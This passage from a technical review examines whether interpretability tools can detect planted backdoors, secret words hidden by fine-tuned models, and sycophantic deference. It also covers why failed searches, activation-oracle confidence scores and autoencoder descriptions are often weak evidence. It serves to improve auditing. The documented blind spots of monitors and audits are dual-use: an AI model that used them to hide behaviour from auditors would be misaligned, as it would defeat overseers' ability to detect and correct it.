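These results undermine any rule that a tool should report a circuit only when the circuit's faithfulness score is above some threshold. Where the score misranks circuits, the tool will withhold some good circuits and report worse ones, and no choice of threshold can fix this. Researchers could use planted models to help calibrate faithfulness, by grouping circuits by score and counting how many in each group are right. But they would have to repeat the calibration for each replacement method, and it might not carry over to models where no one knows the right circuit.

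Geng and colleagues measure a circuit's quality by its behaviour, but a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the model's mechanism. Their experiments show that choosing between circuits by faithfulness can lead to picking the one that behaves worse, but they don't measure how often it leads to picking one with the wrong mechanism.

### No benchmark has an empty case

None of these benchmarks tests a tool on a model where the right answer is "nowhere", or on one where a behaviour has been deliberately spread so thinly that no small set of components carries it. InterpBench describes all 86 of its models as having known circuits, so it can measure how often a tool reports the wrong connections, but not how often it reports connections when there are none.

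Two of the projects trained suitable models but used them for something else. Boglioni and colleagues applied the unlearning methods to a control model with no facts planted in the chosen weights, but only to correct the scores for changes unrelated to those facts. Masiak and colleagues trained models without the backdoor and compared their ability to follow instructions with that of the backdoored models, but do not report searching for circuits in the models without the backdoor.

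Masiak and colleagues' ordinary LoRA adapters, in which all units can be active at once, come closest to a distributed case. In Gemma-2-2b, with adapters across nine layers, the verified circuit contained a median of 69% of the units, compared with 7% for the sparse adapters. Removing a random set of the same size also eliminated the backdoor in the ordinary adapters, but almost never in the sparse ones. The circuit in the ordinary adapters passed the verification rule, but its size and the random control show that it localized the backdoor poorly. Because these models became distributed through ordinary training, there is no planted answer to check the tool against.

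The usual scores would have to change too. AUROC compares true connections with false ones, so it is undefined for a model that has no true ones. Recall, the share of true connections that a tool finds, is also undefined. A benchmark that reports only these measures cannot score an empty case.

### A mixed benchmark, worked through on ten cases

Masiak and colleagues' adapters would be a convenient starting point for a benchmark that measures false-positive localization. It would need four types of model.

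| Type | How to build it | How to check it | Right report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | Let triggered examples change only one group of units | Removing the group ends the backdoor | Names the group |
| Redundant | Plant the backdoor in one group, switch that group off, then plant it in a second | Either group suffices; only removing both ends the backdoor | Names both groups |
| Distributed | Penalise any unit that contributes more than 1% of the effect | The 16 strongest units do little alone, and removing them changes little | "Present, but no small site" |
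| Absent | Use the same trigger in training, but with ordinary answers | The trigger has no effect | "Nothing found" |

The absent models must be trained on data that includes the trigger, because otherwise a tool could identify them by their response to an unfamiliar tag. Even then, they are easy cases for a tool that first checks the model's behaviour, as Masiak and colleagues' rule does. A harder version would plant the backdoor in the base model's weights and have the tool search only the adapters. The model would then show the behaviour, but "nothing found in the adapters" would be the right report. The distributed models would need a pilot study, since the penalty might weaken the backdoor or push it into a form that the check doesn't cover.

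The benchmark would also have to define a correct site. It could require that removing the named units disables the backdoor and that more than half of those units were planted. Masiak and colleagues' median circuit would meet the second requirement when each adapter has eight or four planted units, but not when it has two or one.

The benchmark could give 1 point for a right report, 0 for "inconclusive" and −4 for a wrong report. If a report is right with probability *p*, its expected score is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. This scoring is Chow's rule with an abstention loss of 0.2, on a different scale. A report that names only one of two redundant groups could score 0, because it is good enough for monitoring the backdoor but not for removing it.

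In the invented example below, tool A always returns its highest-ranked units, while tool B can also report that there is no site or that its search was inconclusive.

| Case | Type | Tool A | Points | Tool B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Localized | Right site | 1 | Right site | 1 |
| 2 | Localized | Right site | 1 | Right site | 1 |
| 3 | Localized, faint | Right site | 1 | Inconclusive | 0 |
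| 4 | Redundant | One group | 0 | Both groups | 1 |
| 5 | Redundant | One group | 0 | One group | 0 |
| 6 | Distributed | Names 16 units | −4 | No small site | 1 |
| 7 | Distributed | Names 16 units | −4 | Inconclusive | 0 |
| 8 | Absent | Names 16 units | −4 | Nothing found | 1 |
| 9 | Absent | Names 16 units | −4 | Nothing found | 1 |
| 10 | Absent from the adapters, present elsewhere | Names 16 units | −4 | Names 16 units | −4 |
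| Total | | | −17 | | 2 |

A benchmark with only the three localized cases would rank tool A first, with three right answers to tool B's two. Over all ten cases, tool B is clearly better, although it beats a tool that always answers "inconclusive" by only two points. A tool that always answers "nothing found" would score −25, so the rule doesn't reward giving that answer indiscriminately. With a penalty of 1 instead of 4, tool A would score −2 and tool B 5.

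The total depends on how many cases of each type the benchmark includes, and an auditor may expect a different mix, so the results for each type should be reported separately. On the five distributed and absent cases here, the rate of false-positive localization is 100% for tool A and 20% for tool B. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, since one error in five is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 72%. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's rate is below 5%, a benchmark would need at least 59 cases without a site, and the tool would have to name a site in none of them.

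## When a failed search is evidence that nothing is there

Unless a model has a planted site, nobody can check whether "nothing found" is the right report, so the weight of an empty result depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model contains some mechanism, and a search that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the search would have caught the mechanism 90% of the time, the probability that it is there falls to 9%. If the search would have caught it only 25% of the time, the probability falls to 43%. Researchers rarely know this detection rate, and in some searches it is close to zero.

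### A position where moral directions look random

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a search, from a project on how chat models decide to refuse requests. One question in the project was whether refusal draws on a model's representation of moral content. A direction for moral content is the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another. Several of these directions span a three-dimensional subspace of the activations.

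A researcher can measure how much of another direction lies in this subspace by projecting it, which keeps only the part inside. The score is the length of that part divided by the length of the whole direction, so it is 1 for a direction entirely inside the subspace and 0 for one perpendicular to it. Random directions also score above zero, so Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores.

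In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last token before the chatbot's reply, the threshold was 0.557. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson projected directions known to be moral, holding each one out in turn. They all scored below the threshold, between 0.40 and 0.47. If the refusal direction had scored 0.45 at that token, a researcher without the control might have reported that refusal has no moral content, even though directions known to be moral score in the same range.

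The cause is that the activations at this token vary in few independent ways. The participation ratio measures their effective dimension:

PR = (sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²)

Each λᵢ is the variance of the activations along one eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and these eigenvectors form perpendicular axes. If the variance is equal along ten axes and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2. At this token in OLMo, the ratio was 14.7, compared with 40 to 63 in the text of the request.

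In a space of *d* dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace contains on average 3/*d* of a random direction's squared length, so a typical random score is about √(3/*d*). With 1,000 dimensions that is 0.05, and a moral direction would stand out easily. With 14.7 dimensions it is 0.45, in the middle of the range for the moral directions. The moral directions therefore score about the same as a typical random direction, which is enough to make the test useless at this position. Reblitz-Richardson describes them as scoring lower than random directions, but they score lower only than the threshold.

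A low effective dimension is a warning sign, but the decision has to rest on the positive control. In GPT-OSS-20B, the token where refusal is determined also has a low effective dimension, yet the moral directions scored 0.53 there, above the threshold of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson points out that a rule based on dimension alone would have rejected a position where the test works.

The proposed remedy is to move to another position or use a different measurement, such as the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for the model's moral judgment, which is 0 when they are perpendicular. In OLMo the cosine was at most 0.10, below the threshold of 0.41 for random pairs, and Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the model actively keeps the two directions apart. The figures don't support so strong a claim, because about a third of random pairs would be as close to perpendicular.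 A true cosine of 0.3 would also have fallen below the threshold, so the measurement cannot rule out a moderate relation.

### When the random directions score too high

The opposite failure is a saturated null, in which random directions score so high that almost nothing can beat them. In another set of measurements, the threshold for projection onto the moral subspace was 0.26 in OLMo and 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B. To pass in Qwen, a direction would need 85% of its squared length inside the subspace.

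One dimension of Qwen's activations accounts for 59% of their total variance, so random directions drawn with the same covariance nearly all point along that dimension. The moral subspace overlaps with it, so the random directions project almost completely onto the subspace. A researcher who uses the threshold will then miss real moral content, but without it they may take a score of 0.8 as strong evidence of moral content when random directions score just as high.

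Reblitz-Richardson proposes two repairs. The main one rescales every number in the activations to have the same variance before computing the directions and the threshold. This raised the effective dimension from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. The other removes each number that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. As a check, the repair should not change the verdict for a model without dominant numbers, and it did not change the verdict for OLMo.

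The repairs can also contradict each other. In one test, the refusal direction scored above the controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the position or the prompt format in such a case, because neither repair can be trusted. Rescaling may also flatten a real signal that lies in a few high-variance numbers.

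All this evidence comes from one research programme. It covers four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them. Nobody knows how many failures the checks missed. An earlier paper by the same author reported that a model's late layers were 7 to 15 times more fragile than its early ones. A re-reading after publication caught an error in that result, and correcting for the scale of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2.

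### Positive controls for interventions

A positive control can pass in one model and fail in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested feature labels by removing features one at a time, and the results supported fewer than half of the labels. This could mean that the other labels were wrong or that the test wasn't sensitive enough. The positive control was to remove directions that should matter, namely those along which the model's score for the concept's token rises fastest. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M, but the control failed in Pythia-410M because removing a direction often affected other tokens more than the intended one.

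In the smaller model, removal supported 40% of the labels. If the test catches 90% of real effects, the true share is about 44%. But the control directions were chosen for their strong influence, so the test probably misses a larger share of the weaker effects of ordinary features. In the larger model, a label that removal failed to support may be right or wrong. Support from removal is still evidence for a label, because removing matched control features almost never gave the same result.

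Switching features on where they are normally inactive revealed effects that removing them had missed. Of the labels, 65% passed this second test, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Nearly half of the labels that failed the removal test therefore passed the second.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, treats an empty result as uninformative if the check on a known effect fails at the same site. If the check passes, an empty result limits how large the effect can be with that model, probe and strength of intervention, but it doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability.

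Small samples can make an empty result look far more precise than it is. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning that argued for complying with a harmful request, and none of seven refusals changed. Resampling gave this result a confidence interval of zero width, because every resample of seven identical outcomes is the same. But zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 35%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* marks such cases separately, as having no variation rather than as a precise zero.

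Even the 35% applied only to the text and requests in that first experiment. In a later series with graded arguments, strong arguments turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. The first experiment used only requests the model firmly refused, so a weak push could have had an effect without changing any answers.

### Seven searches for the source of deference

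In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for the site of a behaviour that clearly exists. They gave DeepSeek-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning, 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. With the sentence, the model chose that answer on 112 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the sentence.

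The behaviour is easy to detect from outside. Another language model correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test when given the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the answer key. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning wasn't needed.

To find the site, Li and colleagues used activation patching. They copied activations from the run without the professor's sentence into the run with it, and measured how much of the original preference returned:

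R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the professor's answer. If the sentence lowers m from 4 to −2 and a patch raises it to 1, R is 3/6, or 50%. Values of R below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. Each test compared the average R on questions where the sentence had changed the answer with the average on control questions where it had not. The first average should be higher at a site that carries the professor's influence.

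| Test | Design | Changed cases minus controls |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Compares changed cases with controls matched on question and subject | Not positive |
| Answer position | Checks whether the effect depends only on the position of the professor's answer | Not positive |
| After the reasoning | Repeats the answer-position test at the end of the written reasoning | Not positive |
| Cross-fitted layers | Chooses candidate layers on other cases, then the best layer and token within each case | Not positive |
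| Scan | Tries six layers and the last 24 tokens on 33 changed cases and 33 matched controls | Positive |
| Selected sites | Patches the scan's most promising sites together | Negative |
| Held-out test | Chooses sites on some changed cases and tests them on others | Negative |

The scan's positive result is weak evidence, since the best of 144 combinations of layer and token can easily look positive by chance. Li and colleagues rightly gave more weight to the two follow-up tests, which the scan's result failed.

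The negative differences are hard to interpret because R divides by the effect of the professor's sentence, which can be very small for the controls. If the sentence lowers m from 4.0 to 3.9 on a control question, a patch that adds 0.1 scores 100%. The same 0.1 scores less than 2% on a question where the sentence lowered m from 4 to −2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclude that the mechanism is weaker in the changed cases, because of differences in the denominator and the limits on R. In their initial analysis, 21 of 136 controls had an R of at least 50%, although the sentence hadn't changed the answer in any of them. Reporting the raw change in m as well would show how much of the result comes from the division.

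The scan also left out some obvious places. It covered only the last 24 tokens, which exclude the professor's sentence at the start of the prompt and nearly all of the model's reasoning. By that point, many earlier tokens may carry the sentence's influence. In a selected set of 32 cases, about 73% of the written traces mentioned the professor or the hint. Patching a few late tokens would leave those mentions in place, where the model could still attend to them.

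Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is "monitorable but not compactly localized under the tested methods". They say the susceptibility to authority may be distributed and vary with context, so that no single site or direction accounts for it, or the methods may be too limited to find a compact mechanism. They add that failing to find a site does not show that the written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

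A positive control could help separate these readings, but Li and colleagues describe none for the patching tests. Researchers could build one by training a copy of the model to defer to the professor through a small set of planted units, as Masiak and colleagues did with their backdoor, and running the same seven tests on the copy. If the tests found the planted units, the empty result in the original model would be evidence for distributed computation, but if they missed them, it would be little evidence for either reading.

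### A published failure rate

Developers seldom report how often an interpretability tool finds nothing useful. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) is an exception. It uses attribution graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph traces the steps a model takes from a single prompt to its answer. The graph is built from a partial copy of the model, in which 30 million features that are easier to interpret replace the neurons of the multilayer perceptrons. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the features fail to reproduce.

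Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they had tried, and that the share is hard to quantify precisely. The published case studies all come from these successes. As a measure of coverage, the figure means that the method gave no satisfying answer for about three quarters of the prompts. The estimate is rough because they give neither a count of prompts nor a criterion for a satisfying graph. It also isn't an error rate, since a graph can seem satisfying and still be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this in the case studies by changing the features in the original model and checking the effects.

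"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" shows that an empty result can be ambiguous even when the method works. In some rhyming poems, features for the planned rhyme word were active before the line began, and suppressing them changed the line. The paper reports such features in only about half of the poems investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the 30 million features used in the study don't include one for every planned word.

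Some of the blind spots are known. The original graphs treated each head's attention pattern as fixed and did not explain it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, when the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that it had copied the "B" from the prompt, but not why it had chosen that option. Their extension breaks down each head's attention by feature, and for this question it revealed heads that attended to features marking a correct answer.

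A search can also miss something because the features do not capture it. In a joint replication by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models, but in many cases they could not trace the important circuits because error nodes were so prevalent. They also discuss addition. Earlier work had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, but the graphs showed lookup tables of particular number combinations instead. If the earlier work is right, an auditor who searched the graphs for the helix would have found nothing, although it was there.

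Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write that if their method found no problems in a model, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. If the method had a 25% chance of catching a dangerous mechanism, finding nothing would lower a 50% probability that one is present to 43%. Ten independent searches with the same chance would catch the mechanism 94% of the time, but searches on different prompts can all fail for the same reason. If none of the features represents the mechanism, all ten will miss it.

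The one-quarter figure applies to one method on one model from 2024. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a focus on work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations directly. Each of these tools needs its own detection rate before a failed search can count as evidence that nothing is there.

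### What a negative report should contain

A usable negative report starts with a positive control that passed on the same model, at the same position and with the same outcome measure. A researcher can estimate the weakest effect the search can detect by weakening a known effect step by step until the tool misses it. Reblitz-Richardson recommends reporting the control's score alongside the measurement, the random threshold and the floor, so readers can see whether there was a gap between the threshold and a known positive.

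The report should also give the smallest effect the search could detect. In a comparison of averages, an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. Li and colleagues' scan used 33 pairs. If the within-pair differences in R had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average would be about 0.07, and the scan would often miss differences smaller than about 0.2.

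One of Reblitz-Richardson's results includes both a positive control and a smallest detectable change. The experiment used 23 pairs of requests in OLMo, copying activations from one request in each pair to the other and measuring the change in refusal. Copying all the activations changed refusal by 0.083, which serves as the positive control. Copying only a random three-dimensional part of them changed it by 0.0005, below the smallest detectable change of 0.024. This negative result is meaningful, but a part that carried a quarter of the full effect could still have gone unnoticed.

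More data won't always lower this limit. In a similar experiment, Llama already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so the patch had almost no room to increase refusal. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from saved results that no feasible number of requests would settle the question, and switched to an experiment that reduced refusal instead.

The report should then list the places and methods searched, in enough detail that a reader can see the gaps. An auditor who reads only "Seven patching tests found no site" may think the search was exhaustive. Adding "The scan covered six layers and the last 24 tokens" lets the auditor see that the professor's sentence was outside the search.

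The last part lists the explanations that have not been ruled out. Li and colleagues propose a reporting form that marks each step of an argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. For negative results, "unsupported" is too broad, because it covers both a sensitive test that found no effect and a test too weak to find one. They note on the form that an unsupported step may only reflect inconclusive evidence, but a separate label would be clearer. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), an example from outside interpretability, reports that no positive control was run and that the smallest detectable effect is therefore unknown. It also reports which alternative explanations its checks did not exclude.

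Applied to the search for the source of deference, such a report would look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Positive control | None described for the patching tests |
| Smallest detectable effect | Not established |
| Places and methods searched | Seven patching tests; the scan covered six layers and the last 24 tokens, on 33 changed cases and 33 controls |
| Alternatives not excluded | Distributed computation; a site earlier in the text; several sufficient pathways; a measure of restoration that favours the controls |
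| Verdict | Behaviour present; search for a compact site inconclusive |

The first two entries prevent a verdict of "present, but no small site". An auditor who needs that stronger verdict should run the planted version of the behaviour before searching more layers of the original model.

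## Confidence scores for tools that describe activations in words

Some newer interpretability tools describe activations in ordinary sentences, so they can report that there is nothing to find, which a tool that only ranks heads cannot do. But these tools are language models, and they usually return a fluent answer whatever activations they receive. An auditor therefore needs a way to tell which answers to discard.

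### Asking one model about another's activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations of another model, called the target. The target first processes a prompt, and the researcher records its activations at one layer for, say, the last ten tokens. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" At each placeholder, the researcher replaces the oracle's activation r with

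r + ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

where h is the target's activation and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The added part has the direction of h and the length of r, which keeps it in the range the oracle's training prepared it for. The oracle never receives the target's text.

Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from about a million examples that pair saved activations with a desired output, such as the words near the saved position or an answer about the system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

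### Five confidence scores and twenty secret words

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether a confidence score could help. It used 20 target models, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word, such as "moon" or "blue", without ever writing it. With 100 prompts for each target and three wordings of the question, this gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The four oracles had 8 to 27 billion parameters, and their accuracy ranged from 17% to 65% across oracles and methods.

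| Method | Where the confidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Answer probability | The probability the oracle gives to the tokens of its answer |
| Agreement | The share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one |
| Self-reported number | The number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is |
| Label scoring | The probability the oracle gives to "very high" out of five confidence labels |
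| Forced choice | The probability of the best-scoring candidate, after rescaling the probabilities of the 20 secret words to add up to one |

Torrielli and colleagues measured calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, by sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. For example, if one band has 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% and 75% of them are right, and another has the other 40 with an average confidence of 30% and 25% are right, the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. The table gives this error for each oracle, named after its base model. The last column gives the AUROC for using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

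| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B | AUROC across oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 25.5 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 0.666 to 0.905 |
| Agreement | 5.7 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 13.4 | 0.724 to 0.887 |
| Self-reported number | 58.2 | 75.3 | 78.3 | 56.2 | 0.404 to 0.531 |
| Label scoring | 42.5 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 8.8 | 0.635 to 0.813 |
| Forced choice | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 0.922 to 0.959 |

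The self-reported numbers are not useful as confidence scores. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right on only 21.7% of samples, which accounts for its error of 78.3 points. On Qwen3.6-27B, the number was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Label scoring uses nearly the same question but provides some information. The most likely label is almost always "very high", but its probability tends to be higher when the answer is right.

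A confidence score can have a low calibration error and still separate right from wrong answers poorly. Answer probability on Gemma-2-9B has the lowest calibration error in the table, 3.7 points, but its AUROC is only 0.666.

Torrielli and colleagues show two of the oracle's answers about a Qwen3.6-27B target that hides the word "blue". One answer was right and the other wrong, but the oracle reported 100% confidence in both. Agreement across 20 samples was 75% (15 samples) for the right answer and 10% (two samples) for the wrong one. If no answer came up more than twice in the second case, the oracle gave at least ten different answers. An auditor who required 50% confidence would keep both answers if they used the self-reported scores, but only the right one if they used agreement.

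Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, so 75% agreement does not necessarily mean a 75% probability of being right. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 2.0 cut the calibration error from 47.9 to 7.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy from 23% to 17% and the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.77. The table uses a temperature of 1.0, which Torrielli and colleagues recommend when there are no labelled examples. An auditor who knows five of the secret words can use them to choose a temperature that brings the calibration error on the other words close to its minimum.

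They also conclude that, given more labelled data, a rescaled answer probability is about as useful as agreement and needs one generation instead of twenty. How well the rescaling works on secret words outside the labelled data varies between oracles. This matters to an auditor looking for an unknown secret, which won't be in the labelled data either. Torrielli and colleagues fitted a standard two-parameter rescaling to ten words and tested it on the other ten. The error fell from 14.2 to 3.0 points on Qwen3.6-27B and from 18.4 to 4.0 on Gemma-3-27B. On Qwen3-8B it fell only from 17.2 to 12.8, although it fell from 25.8 to 1.8 when both halves of the data covered all the words. On Gemma-2-9B, rescaling raised the error on unseen words from 7.2 to 10.1.

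### Every model had a secret

Forced choice did best partly because it rules out useless answers. In free text, 98% to 100% of the wrong answers named none of the 20 words and were instead "secret", "password", "yes" or blank. On those samples, forced choice found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The activations often contained information that the written answer did not, so a free-text answer without a secret word is weak evidence that there is no secret.

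But forced choice must name one of the 20 words. Suppose the oracle gives "gold" a probability of 0.0006 and the other 19 words a combined 0.0004. After rescaling, "gold" has a confidence of 60%, even though the oracle gave almost all its probability to answers that aren't on the list. The method needs a twenty-first option for "no secret" and a way to score words the auditor didn't think of.

The scoring of free-text answers has a related problem, because it counts any output without one of the 20 words as an error, even an empty one. On Qwen3.6-27B, 14% of the outputs were empty. The rule is the same for all the methods, and an empty answer is a miss when every target has a secret, but it harms an auditor much less than a wrong word does. If empty outputs counted as abstentions, that oracle's coverage would be 86%, and its accuracy would rise from 23% of all cases to 27% of the cases it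 answered.

An auditor with the list could go further and ignore every answer that isn't on it, which doesn't require a confidence score. On Qwen3-8B, 41.4% of the free-text answers were right, and only about 2% of the wrong ones named another word from the list. So about 43% of the answers would remain, and roughly 97% of those would be right.

Both results come from models known to hide one of the listed words, and the study has no target without a secret. Torrielli and colleagues reason that without the activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 secrets, so it could be right at most once in 20 tries. This gives a baseline for accuracy, but it can't show how often an oracle would name a word with high confidence when the target has no secret.

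Calibration on models with secrets does not answer that question either. Suppose a tool names a word at 80% confidence for each of 100 such models and is right for 80 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the auditor adds 100 models without secrets, and the same tool names a word at 80% confidence for half of them, only 80 of its 150 answers are right. Its accuracy at 80% confidence has fallen to 53% because the mix of models changed.

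One control is to give the oracle activations from the original chat model, before anyone trained it to keep a secret. An easier control, which needs no new model, is to delete the right word from the list and record the confidence score that forced choice gives to the best of the remaining 19. If that score is often above 80%, it can't be used to detect that the true answer is missing.

### Keeping only the answers that agree

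In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sample ten answers from the oracle and abstain unless at least 80% of them agree. On a secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this rule. With it, the oracle answered in 19.4% of cases and was right in 94.3% of those.

In 1,000 cases, the filter gives 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and 806 abstentions, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. It removes nearly all the errors, along with about three fifths of the right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. With 1 point for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, as in the benchmark sketched earlier, the filter raises the total score from −1,670 to 139.

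An abstention under this rule is poor evidence that the model has no secret, because some words are much harder to recover than others. In Torrielli and colleagues' data, the Gemma-2-9B oracle's most common answer out of 20 was right in 63% of the samples for "jump" and in none of the 300 samples for "wave".

Agreement also measures consistency rather than accuracy. The filter works for secret words because wrong answers there tend to vary, but wrong answers to yes-or-no questions can be consistent. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. In a test for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. If an oracle gave the same default answer each time it was sampled, agreement would be high and the filter would accept the answer. An auditor who asked whether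 a model was hiding something could then receive a unanimous "No" that was just the oracle's default, with no indication that the oracle had found nothing.

The oracle's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" were still informative in that test. Ranking the cases by the difference between the two gave an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues recommend using this difference instead of the written answer. The auditor would still need some cases where the correct answer is known to be "Yes" and some where it is known to be "No" to set the threshold between them.

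### Text from which the activation can be rebuilt

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an NLA built from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short passages, and the reconstructor turns those passages back into an activation. Both first train on Claude's summaries of the text the target model was reading. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor closely match the original activation.

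The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This score may not indicate how likely the explanation's claims are to be true.

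The share of variance that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains can't serve as a confidence score for its claims, at least for the small model studied in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026). They trained one NLA normally and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%, even though 99.3% of the latter's claims were implausible given the text. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible by the end of training, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

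The score probably depends mostly on a small part of each description, so the other claims can be wrong without lowering it much. The last passage usually quotes the final token the target model has processed, and Claude tended to quote it correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA that started from only these last passages explained 67% of the variance.

### Unsupported claims in texts that still predict behaviour

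*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model judge split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. The second column below gives the share of claims that the source contradicted or did not support.

For the other columns, the judge received only the description. It had to pick the source text's real continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over these three outcomes.

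| Target model | Claims without support | Right continuation chosen | Behaviour predicted (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% | 65.1% |

A description can get details wrong and still help a reader predict how the text continues. One source text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis" and included two other names, all wrong. A reader would still learn that the text was revealing someone's real name, which is enough to pick out the right continuation.

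The behaviour scores are less impressive than they look, because Lek and colleagues took the activations for them at the first token of the target's reply, and NLA descriptions tend to quote the latest token. If a reply opens with a word typical of refusals, the description may just repeat that word.

Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs of their own and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.96, although the index they used also counts writing defects such as repetition. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this doesn't establish that better reconstruction causes more unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims while training NLAs for Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model, the training data or the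 judge.

### Is an unsupported claim a false one?

A description claiming that the text names Kristopher Ellis is wrong about the text if the name isn't there. But an NLA is supposed to describe the activation, which can contain information that is not in the text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the message suggested it. A judge comparing the descriptions with the message would have found no support for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language, which fits the NLA's descriptions.

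Zhang and Turner call claims "implausible" instead of "false" for this reason. Still, most unsupported claims are probably not discoveries of this kind. Three different real names for one singer can't all be right, and the simpler explanation for an invented quotation is that the verbalizer guessed. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation from their count, so an auditor can't use the 76% to 93% range to estimate how often those claims are wrong.

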